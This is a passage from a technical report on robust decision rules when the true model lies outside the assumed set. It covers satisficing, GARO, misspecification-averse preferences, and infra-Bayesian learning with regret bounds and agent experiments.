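Randomising reduces the jump. For a target of 6.81, continuing with certainty requires k = 33.8, but continuing with probability 0.105 and otherwise taking the safe option requires only k = 4.4.

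Setting a target below the full robust value can also help where no Lipschitz constant exists. For the earlier process that collapses with probability √θ, no finite k supports a target of 10, the full robust value, but a target of 9 needs a k of only about 1,350. The reduction of 1 absorbs the loss near θ = 0, where the loss grows fastest.

Long and colleagues report that robust satisficing improved several measures of performance on new data in two problems, choosing a portfolio and planning stock across a network.

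Kurtz and van Parys argue that satisficing is often a form of robust optimisation. They prove that some satisficing solution is also a robust solution for a ball of some radius if the cost is convex in the decision and concave in the unknown parameter, and the sets of decisions and parameters are convex and bounded. The lottery above fits this pattern because it is a robust policy for the set from 0 to 0.0523, where both options have a worst case of 6.8 and every mixture of them is equally good.

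The result can fail when the decision-maker can't mix options. Kurtz and van Parys give an example with three decisions whose worst-case costs at radius r are 2r, 1 + r and roughly 0.5 + 1.77r. With a target cost of 0.5, satisficing picks the third, because 1 + r misses the target at r = 0 and 2r rises faster than the third. Yet at every radius one of the other two has a lower worst-case cost.

Even where the equivalence holds, satisficing lets the user choose a target instead of a radius, which may be easier. A more serious objection from Kurtz and van Parys is that the rule has no solution if the worst-case cost grows faster than linearly with distance, as it does in their hub-siting problem when customers can be arbitrarily far away. With bounded rewards and a finite L, the rule has a solution for any target up to the robust value, since k = γLR/(1 − γ)² suffices.

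### Staying close to the best worst case at every distance

Kurtz and van Parys propose a benchmark that changes with distance. Suppose that someone knew the truth to be within r of the set. They could enlarge the set by exactly r and earn its robust value. A policy's adversarial regret at r is the amount by which its own worst case over the enlarged set falls short of that robust value. Globalized adversarial regret optimisation, or GARO, picks the policy with the smallest α such that

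adversarial regret at r ≤ α·φ(r) for every r in a chosen range.

The rate function φ sets how much more regret is acceptable at larger distances. If φ is constant, α limits the absolute gap to the benchmark, and if φ is the benchmark's cost, α limits the gap as a fraction of that cost.

In the example with a constant φ = 1, the safe option's adversarial regret is largest at r = 0, where it is 6.897 − 6.8 = 0.097. Continuing has no regret at r = 0 but a regret of 0.306 at r = 0.01. Without lotteries between the two options, GARO therefore prefers the safe option if the range extends to 0.01, and prefers continuing only if the range ends before r = 0.0046. GARO requires the designer to choose the range and φ, but not k or a target.

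Unlike adversarial regret, Savage's regret also penalises missed gains in favourable cases. Kurtz and van Parys show that this can lead to worse decisions. In one instance of the hub problem, the location that minimises the largest Savage regret has a higher worst-case cost at every radius than the location chosen by trusting the forecast. GARO's location has a worst-case cost within 0.046 of the benchmark at every radius. No decision can have lower adversarial regret than a GARO solution at all radii at once.

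The main theorem about GARO concerns data of unknown quality. Suppose an unknown share of the records is corrupt. For each assumed share, a statistician has an estimate with an error bound that holds if the true share is no larger. Assuming the largest possible share is safe but wasteful. With the relative φ, GARO finds one decision whose loss is at most 1 + α times the robust loss available to someone who knew the share. This comparison rounds the share up to the next value on a grid and uses a slightly stricter confidence level. The guarantee holds with the chosen confidence whatever the true share is. If the loss is the distance between estimate and truth, α is at most 1 whenever the error bounds hold, and the theorem gives the factor of 2 that the statistician Oleg Lepskii proved in 1993.

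The experiments use a knapsack problem in which the aim is to buy enough of 50 items to reach a required total weight at the lowest cost, when the costs are uncertain. Kurtz and van Parys combined five problems with five random data sets of 5,000 cost vectors, and kept a fifth of each data set for testing. With normally distributed costs, robust optimisation balanced average and worst-case cost well only when the uncertainty set was very small, with a size parameter at most 12 per cent of the value needed to cover 99 per cent of the training data. Those uncertainty sets contained no training or test points, so the formal guarantee never applied to the cases in which the decisions did well.

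GARO gave better trade-offs between average and worst-case cost than the other methods when φ(r) = (1 + r)^q with q of at least 0.5. Satisficing came close but was sensitive to its target, which Kurtz and van Parys varied from 1.2 to 2 times the predicted cost. Ordinary regret either reproduced the decision based on the prediction alone or did very badly. With heavy-tailed costs, GARO again had the best trade-offs, but for q of 1 or more its worst-case costs were higher than those of most other methods. GARO took about 6 seconds per problem with normally distributed costs, while the others took a second or less.

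GARO's guarantees were also tighter over the range where the test data lay. This may be partly because the satisficing rule in these tests allowed the cost to rise in proportion to the squared distance, while the worst-case cost rises in proportion to the distance itself, so the allowance cannot track the worst-case cost closely over a wide range. The tests also provide little evidence about near misses, because each test point was a single draw of 50 costs, and such draws typically lie far from the average.

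Kurtz and van Parys don't guarantee that α will be small. A large α means that no single decision stays close to the benchmark at all distances. They treat only one-off decisions in which the uncertainty affects the objective, and leave multistage problems to future work.

### Charging for distance from the structured models

Economists reach a similar rule from axioms about rational choice. In Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, the credal set consists of "structured" models, which have a scientific or economic rationale, but the decision-maker fears that none of them is correct. The decision-maker therefore takes the worst case over all probability distributions, and adds a charge that makes distant ones count for less. With the payoff f measured in units of utility, an option's score is

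J(f) = min over all p of {E_p[f] + min over q in C of c(p, q)}.

The charge c(p, q) is never negative and is zero only if p = q. A low charge represents a strong fear of misspecification. If the charge is k times the distance from the set, J equals the t of the globalized counterpart, so operations researchers and economists arrived at the same quantity.

The axioms concern two rankings. A "dominance" ranking contains only the comparisons that the decision-maker could defend to others, and may leave some pairs of options unranked. A "behavioural" ranking covers every pair, since the decision-maker must eventually choose. The behavioural ranking must agree with the dominance ranking on every pair that the dominance ranking covers. It must also favour a sure payoff over an uncertain option unless the dominance ranking puts the uncertain option at least as high. These axioms, together with conditions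 that tie both rankings to the structured models, hold exactly when the behavioural ranking has the form J. One option then ranks above another in the dominance ranking only if it scores at least as well for each structured model taken alone, including the penalty for errors in that model.

If the penalty is infinite for every distribution outside C, J reduces to maximin, the worst case over C. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a decision-maker neutral towards misspecification if they prefer one option to another whenever every model in C gives it higher expected utility. They prove that a decision-maker who uses J is neutral in this sense only if J is maximin. A maximin decision-maker is therefore cautious about which model in C is right, but not concerned that all of them may be wrong.

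The most convenient charge is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, which is also called relative entropy. In this entropic case the minimum over all p has a closed form:

J(f) = min over q in C of −λ log E_q[exp(−f/λ)].

The score uses only models in C, so the decision-maker never has to list the unstructured ones. For the earlier bet, which pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.291 at λ = 1, 0.390 at λ = 12 and 0.394 at λ = 20, and it approaches the robust value of 0.40 as λ grows. A decision-maker with λ below about 12 prefers the sure payment of 0.39. At λ = 12 the minimising p is 0.380, so the decision-maker acts as if the truth might lie about 0.02 outside the set.

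### When the charge changes nothing

The entropic score is below the worst case over C for any finite λ. The divergence grows only with the square of a small error, so a small step outside the set always lowers the option's expected payoff by more than the penalty adds back.

A charge proportional to total variation behaves differently. Let c(p, q) = κ·τ(p, q), with κ at least as large as the range of payoffs, max f − min f. By the inequality for a single bet, E_p[f] is at least E_q[f] − (max f − min f)·τ(p, q). Adding the charge gives

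E_p[f] + κ·τ(p, q) ≥ E_q[f]

for every p and every q in C. Leaving the set thus never lowers the score, and choosing p = q attains E_q[f], so J(f) is exactly the worst case over C.

For policies, the simulation lemma replaces the one-shot inequality, and the penalty needed is γLR/(1 − γ)² per unit of distance from C. Since J is a minimum over all models, a policy's value in the true environment is at least J minus the penalty for that environment. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, state this inequality for statistical estimators, with losses in place of values. When the penalty is large enough to make J equal to the robust value, the inequality for the robust policy becomes the central bound, V(π_C, θ*) ≥ V_C − B(δ).

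The equivalence depends on the stakes. In the bet, κ = 1 gives maximin. If the prize rises to 2, the same κ is too small, and the minimising p falls to 0. The score is then 0.40 instead of 0.80, the worst case within the set. The representation theorem allows payoffs of any size, so no finite κ makes the decision-maker neutral in all decisions. When the payoff range is at most κ, though, they make the same choices as a maximin decision-maker.

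A total variation penalty also conflicts with one of the axioms if every structured model gives some event probability zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues require indifference between two options that have identical payoffs with probability 1 under every structured model. The penalty must then be infinite for any distribution that gives such an event positive probability, but a total variation penalty is finite there. They mention a more general penalty for distance from a set, which could include this case, but leave its analysis to later work.

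The axiom matters for the most dangerous near miss in the earlier examples. If C contains only θ = 0, a collapse has probability zero under every model in C. A decision-maker who satisfies the axiom is then indifferent between a policy with insurance against collapse and the same policy without it, even if the insurance is free. Lowering λ in the entropic rule doesn't change this, because the divergence stays infinite. A rule with a penalty based on total variation, or on the distance between parameters, instead takes the possible collapse into account.

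### Choosing the charge

All these rules need a number that can't be read off the set, and in the example any k below 33.3 reverses the choice. Ben-Tal and colleagues make the sensitivities part of the optimisation, but the designer must then choose how much weight to give them. Long and colleagues observe that planners who use ordinary ambiguity sets face a similar choice, and that in practice they usually set the size by cross-validation (testing candidate sizes on held-out data) rather than by a theoretical confidence level. In *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022) set the target relative to the result expected from a plan that trusts the prediction, to reach a desired level of fragility. Kurtz and van Parys warn that tests on held-out data can mislead when the data are limited or biased, and describe the choice of φ as a design judgement.

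For estimation, Andrews and colleagues agree that the researcher must specify a degree of aversion to misspecification. In large samples, however, with squared error and no restriction on how the model may be wrong, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimator is optimal under their entropic criterion whatever the degree of aversion. Where the degree does matter, they look for estimators that do reasonably well at every degree. In a case with one parameter and one restriction, two simple families of such estimators adapt almost as well as far more flexible ones.

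"Robust satisficing" is also the name of a different norm, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND recommend for long-term policy under deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss whether that norm seems plausible only because its users tacitly rely on probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. One could ask the same about k, since someone who lowers it presumably thinks that distant models are likely enough to matter, and could be asked how likely they are.

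Taking distant models into account can also bring back the pessimism that the set was meant to limit. At k = 10, the t for continuing depends on θ = 0.222, more than four times the highest value in C. With a total variation penalty just below the payoff range, the score of the original bet depends on p = 0, the most distant model. With an entropic penalty, the model that determines the score moves outwards gradually, which is an advantage when the set rules out no important outcome.

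Li and Xing (2022) argue in *Globalized Distributionally Robust Optimization Based on Samples* that wider coverage need not make a decision much more conservative. They build a core set from the data and subtract a penalty from the losses at outcomes outside it, arguing that these outcomes are too improbable to deserve full weight. This argument about rare outcomes under a distribution is weaker when the entire model may be wrong, because a distant θ affects every step of the process.

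Another remedy is to limit how far the worst case can reach. Andrews and colleagues do this with a "constrained multiplier" criterion, which applies the entropic penalty only to distributions that satisfy conditions the researcher trusts. In the example, suppose engineers are certain that θ is at most 0.08. The t for continuing then rises from 5.056 to 6.114 at k = 10, and from 6.206 to 6.414 at k = 20. The safe option is still better in both cases. But the guarantee now covers only values of θ up to 0.08, so it again depends on the assumption that the truth lies in a known set.

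Even a well-chosen penalty on distance from C may need to change when C does. If the penalty is fixed, adding models to C either lowers an option's score or leaves it unchanged. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set might also reduce the fear that all its members are wrong, which would justify a higher penalty and could raise an option's score.

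## Infra-Bayesian agents and credal sets over whole histories

Unlike the decision rules so far, which start from one credal set, an infra-Bayesian agent starts from many and has to learn which of them fit the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for learners whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy calls this the problem of non-realizability and explains that the theory borrows from imprecise probability to solve it.

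An exact model of a world that contains the agent would be too large for the agent to hold. The sceptical essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a second, logical obstacle, which is that an agent with an exact model of itself could look up the model's prediction and do the opposite. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, adds that no learner can start by treating every environment as possible, because theorems show that no learning method does well everywhere.

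### Hypotheses about part of the world

A classical hypothesis gives a probability for every next observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, can leave some of these probabilities unspecified. For a learner watching a stream of bits, one possible law is that every even-numbered bit is 1. Its credal set contains every distribution over infinite sequences that puts a 1 in each even position, however the odd bits behave. In general, a law assigns each policy a closed, convex set of distributions over whole histories, which are complete sequences of actions and observations.

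*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) builds its models from single rounds. A model M assigns each action a set of distributions over the next observation. An environment satisfies M if its next-observation distribution lies in that set after every history and for every action. The environment may choose a different member of the set each time, depending on the full history. M's robust value is the highest worst-case expected reward of any action. A successful learner's average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds this value for every model that the environment satisfies. Infra-Bayesian papers call the remaining gap "regret". This report calls it a guarantee shortfall, because those papers measure it from the robust value rather than the best attainable value.

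Learning with sets also needs a careful update rule. Take Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones in an unknown mix. One marble is drawn. If it is yellow, the decision-maker wins 1. Otherwise, they are told it isn't yellow and bet on red or blue, again for a prize of 1. In advance, the best plan is to bet on blue, which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, while the plan to bet on red may win with probability only 1/3. But if the decision-maker conditions every distribution in the set on "not yellow", the worst-case probability becomes 0 for blue and 1/3 for red, so they switch to red. This lowers the plan's guaranteed probability of winning from 2/3 to 1/3.

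Infra-Bayesian updating prevents the switch by keeping an offset with each distribution, equal to the expected value from the cases the observation rules out. If a share b of the marbles is blue, the offset for the yellow ones is 2/3 − b. A bet on blue then still scores b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, and a bet on red scores 1 − b, which is 1/3 at worst. This matters for a near miss because the central bound starts from the guarantee of the policy the agent actually follows.

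### Whether sets only move the assumption

Critics object that the guarantee still depends on a realizability assumption, now applied to sets rather than points. Infra-Bayesian theory assumes that some law contains the environment, whereas classical theory assumes that some hypothesis describes it. Defenders reply that the infra-Bayesian assumption is much weaker, because a set can be exactly right about some properties of the environment without specifying the rest.

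The sceptical essay gives a good example for the defenders. Suppose that each bad observation adds a loss of 1, and that bad observations occur at exactly the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. Models with finitely many states assign a vanishingly small probability to a long run of this pattern, so a classical learner can meet its guarantee on all of them and still behave badly when the pattern appears. But the pattern exactly satisfies a simple law, under which every position divisible by 4 or 9 is good and the rest are left open. In the law's worst case, two thirds of the observations are bad, whereas the real share is 6/π², about 0.608. A learner that meets the law's guarantee can therefore lose at most 0.059 per step through its own bad choices.

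The same arithmetic leads to the main criticism, that an agent may waste any value it receives beyond the worst case because the guarantee limits only its total loss. In the essay's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns, but on a day full of pleasant surprises the guarantee no longer rules out touching it. Closing this gap requires laws detailed enough to account for most good events, and the essay's author doubts that a realistic agent could hold them all. A commenter concedes that the regret bound permits such behaviour, but argues that a natural algorithm follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so.

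Ordinary Bayesians can learn some partial truths too. The essay cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable pattern. If the even-numbered bits of a sequence are always the same, the method learns to predict them whatever the odd-numbered bits are. The result concerns prediction, though, and an agent whose actions may have delayed effects faces a harder problem.

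The central bound means that a law has to be only nearly true to give a useful guarantee. Without it, the law about even bits guarantees nothing in a world where one even bit in 10,000 is wrong. This helps the defenders, since few interesting laws about the physical world hold without exception. However, the bound also applies to a set with one member, so a classical agent that plans with a slightly wrong model also loses only a little, at least over short horizons. Small errors are therefore no reason to prefer sets. The case for sets rests on things that the agent can't model even approximately, such as odd bits chosen by another agent. Critics can still object that some law in the class must be close to the truth and have a useful robust value. Closeness is still an assumption about the world, though a less demanding one than membership.

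### The bound for histories

Suppose that after every history and action, the true next-observation distribution is within total variation distance τ of one that the law allows there. If the law restricts each history separately, as a rectangular set does, these nearby distributions together form an environment that satisfies the law. They may not if the law links histories, for instance by requiring a coin to have the same unknown bias throughout. In that case, we need the stronger assumption that a single member of the law is within τ of the truth after every history.

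Now run the robust policy in the true environment and in this nearby one. By the overlap argument, which doesn't need a Markov state that summarises the past, the two still share at least (1 − τ)ᵗ of their probability after t observations. If each reward depends on the latest observation and lies in a range of width R, the shortfall is at most

R Σ γᵗ[1 − (1 − τ)ᵗ⁺¹] = τR/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γτ)).

This is Lobel and Parr's bound without the γ in the numerator, because an error now affects the reward in the same step. For τ = 0.01 and R = 1, the loss is at most 0.92 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 50.3 out of 100 at γ = 0.99.

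A single total variation distance between the two distributions over whole infinite histories can be 1 for any τ above 0. For two coins that land heads with probability 0.50 and 0.51, the distance is 0.01 for one toss, about 0.08 for 100 tosses and 0.68 for 10,000. For infinite sequences it is exactly 1, because the share of heads converges to 0.50 with the first coin and to 0.51 with the second, and no sequence does both.

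Discounting repairs this by giving late differences little weight. Let the distance between two histories be γᵗ if they agree for t steps and differ at the next one. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric is the Wasserstein distance between distributions over histories when probability has to move over distances of this kind. One can draw the two histories jointly so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − τ. The average distance between them is then at most

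Σ γᵗ(1 − τ)ᵗτ = τ/(1 − γ + γτ),

which is 0.092 for the two coins at γ = 0.9. Histories that first differ after t steps have discounted rewards at most γᵗR/(1 − γ) apart, so the total reward changes by at most R/(1 − γ) per unit of distance. Multiplying the two limits gives the history bound again. As γ approaches 1, the limit on the distance rises to 1 and the repair stops working.

### Environments that react to the policy

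Some environments respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent one ("two-boxing"). A predictor fills the opaque box according to a forecast of the agent's choice. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, the transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and is empty otherwise.

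Suppose a law puts the predictor's accuracy anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. One-boxing is then worth at least 6 and two-boxing may be worth only 2, so the robust policy is to one-box, with a guarantee of 6. If the predictor actually recognises one-boxers with probability 0.58, the agent earns 5.8. The shortfall of 0.2 is exactly what the one-shot inequality allows for τ = 0.02 and a payoff range of 10. The predictor's treatment of two-boxers does not affect the shortfall, because the agent never two-boxes. The inequality requires the true environment to be close to the law only under the robust policy.

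Regret also depends on the other policies. If the same predictor mistakes every two-boxer for a one-boxer, two-boxing earns 11 and the regret is 5.2. The law allows a mistaken forecast with probability at most 0.4, so the true environment is far from the law under two-boxing. This breaks the inequality in the earlier derivation of the regret bound that compares the best policy's value in the true environment with its value in members of the set. A regret bound therefore also requires the true environment to be close to the law under the comparison policy, and an agent that always one-boxes gathers no evidence about whether it is.

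### What the regret theorems cover

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies repeated decisions in which only what the agent learns and how nature reacts carry over from one round to the next. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one district drive to the beach or the cinema in unpredictable proportions, but the expected total of their trips is an unknown constant. The credal set fixes only this expected total and the expected traffic on a road that crosses both routes.

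Kosoy's algorithm drops hypotheses that fit the data badly and acts on the most optimistic of the rest. For classes of hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, the regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, so the average regret per round goes to zero. This holds whichever hypothesis in the class is true, and for anything nature does that the hypothesis allows. But if the district's total rises on hot days, no hypothesis in the class is true, so the theorem doesn't apply.

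Such an error can have little direct effect on waiting time. If both intersections use the same timings, the split between beach and cinema has no effect on the total. With green and red phases of one minute each, and expected traffic of 0.6 from the district and 0.4 on the crossing road, the waiting time is 0.35 in Kosoy's normalised units, and it rises to 0.355 if the district's total is really 0.62. The error is more dangerous for learning, because the algorithm's tolerance for a bad fit shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times it repeats a setting. It may therefore eventually drop a hypothesis that is wrong by any fixed amount. The learner can then move away from the truth, like the earlier learner that kept only the worse of its two models.

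Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to problems with states by treating the policy for a whole episode as one action and everything that happens in the episode as one observation. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, their regret bound grows as H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T growth. The bound applies only to environments that satisfy some model in the class.

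They also explain why they don't add a term for distance from the class, as some other work does. Such a term typically requires the model to be close to the truth uniformly over the state space, but realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. The same objection applies to the history bound above, where τ is a maximum over all histories. One of their proofs suggests an answer. It uses models that make a prediction for only one action in each state and allow every distribution for the others. Where a model allows every distribution, its distance from the truth is zero, but the agent's robust value is lower. A set can therefore allow for large errors in a few known places, while the near-miss bound covers small errors everywhere else.

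Merging the states of a detailed model is another way to get a partial truth. Suppose a machine breaks down permanently with probability 0.02 per step when new and 0.05 when worn, and the agent ignores wear. The agent then assigns the merged state "running" the whole interval of breakdown probabilities from 0.02 to 0.05. The detailed process satisfies this coarse description exactly, whatever the pattern of wear, so every guarantee for the coarse process carries over. The guarantees don't cover a breakdown probability outside the interval, but merging states can't increase total variation distance, so an error of τ in the detailed model is an error of at most τ in the coarse one. If the machine yields a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, running it guarantees a discounted value of 6.897. If worn machines break down with probability 0.06 instead, the value is still at least 6.494, as in the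 earlier example.

### Near misses during learning

When the true environment lies just outside the credal set, a learner can lose much more value than an agent that already knows the law. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every round offers the same choice. An agent that knows the law plays its robust action each time and loses at most τ per round. A learner's action depends on everything it has seen, so its expected reward in round t can be off by as much as 1 − (1 − τ)ᵗ. When τT is small, the total loss over T rounds can approach τT²/2.

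Some learners do lose about this much. One example is a learner that plays the right action until it sees an observation that the law rules out, then plays a useless action from then on. This flaw loses no value if the law is true, so a regret bound can't exclude it. But if the observation occurs with probability τ per round, the learner eventually loses almost all the value it could have obtained. For a learner whose regret is √T when the law is true, the average shortfall at τ = 0.001 can reach about 0.15 after 100 rounds and 0.40 after 1,000. The guarantee gets worse with more experience, even though infra-Bayesian theory defines successful learning by what happens as the horizon goes to infinity.

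Enlarging the hypotheses solves much of this problem. If a learner replaces each model with the set of all distributions within τ of it, the truth satisfies one of the enlarged models exactly, and that model's value falls by at most τ. If the regret on the enlarged class is still √T, the average shortfall is at most 1/√T + τ, which is 0.002 after a million rounds when τ = 0.001. Appel and Kosoy already use such "fattened" models, but they do so to cover an infinite class with finitely many sets. Their margin shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so it wouldn't protect against a fixed error for long. A permanent margin again requires someone to choose its size in advance.

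### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. Its beliefs are a list of probability models, each with a weight and an offset like those in the urn example. The agent averages hypotheses when it has prior probabilities for them. Otherwise it keeps them separate and judges each policy by the worst one for it. It stores only the extreme points of the resulting set, because a worst case can always be found among them. At each step it compares a grid of policies, including randomised ones, and follows the one with the best worst case. With a single model in the list, it matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly in four tests.

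In the first test of caution, two arms pay 1 with probabilities that may change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per pull. Its worst case was better than the Bayesian agents', but the researchers had given each of those agents a prior concentrated on a single corner of the allowed range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. In Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

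The third experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case, while the Bayesian agents use a prior probability that may be wrong. The table shows the results for agents that always take the action they currently rate highest.

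| True probability of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior can cause, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about a hundred times that of a well-informed Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows linearly with time.

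None of these experiments tests a near miss, because the true environment always satisfied the agent's hypotheses. A near miss would have a mild effect in the two-armed test with changing probabilities. If the second arm's probability fell to 0.38, the agent would earn 0.02 less per pull than its guarantee. A near miss could do more harm in the experiment with catastrophes, because its rewards span a range of 1,001. Under every hypothesis, the arm that gives rewards less often is harmless. If that arm had a 0.0001 chance of losing 1,000 on each pull, the average loss would be 0.1 per pull, a third of what the arm otherwise earns. After such a catastrophe, the only hypotheses consistent with it would be those in which this arm is the trap and the other is safe.
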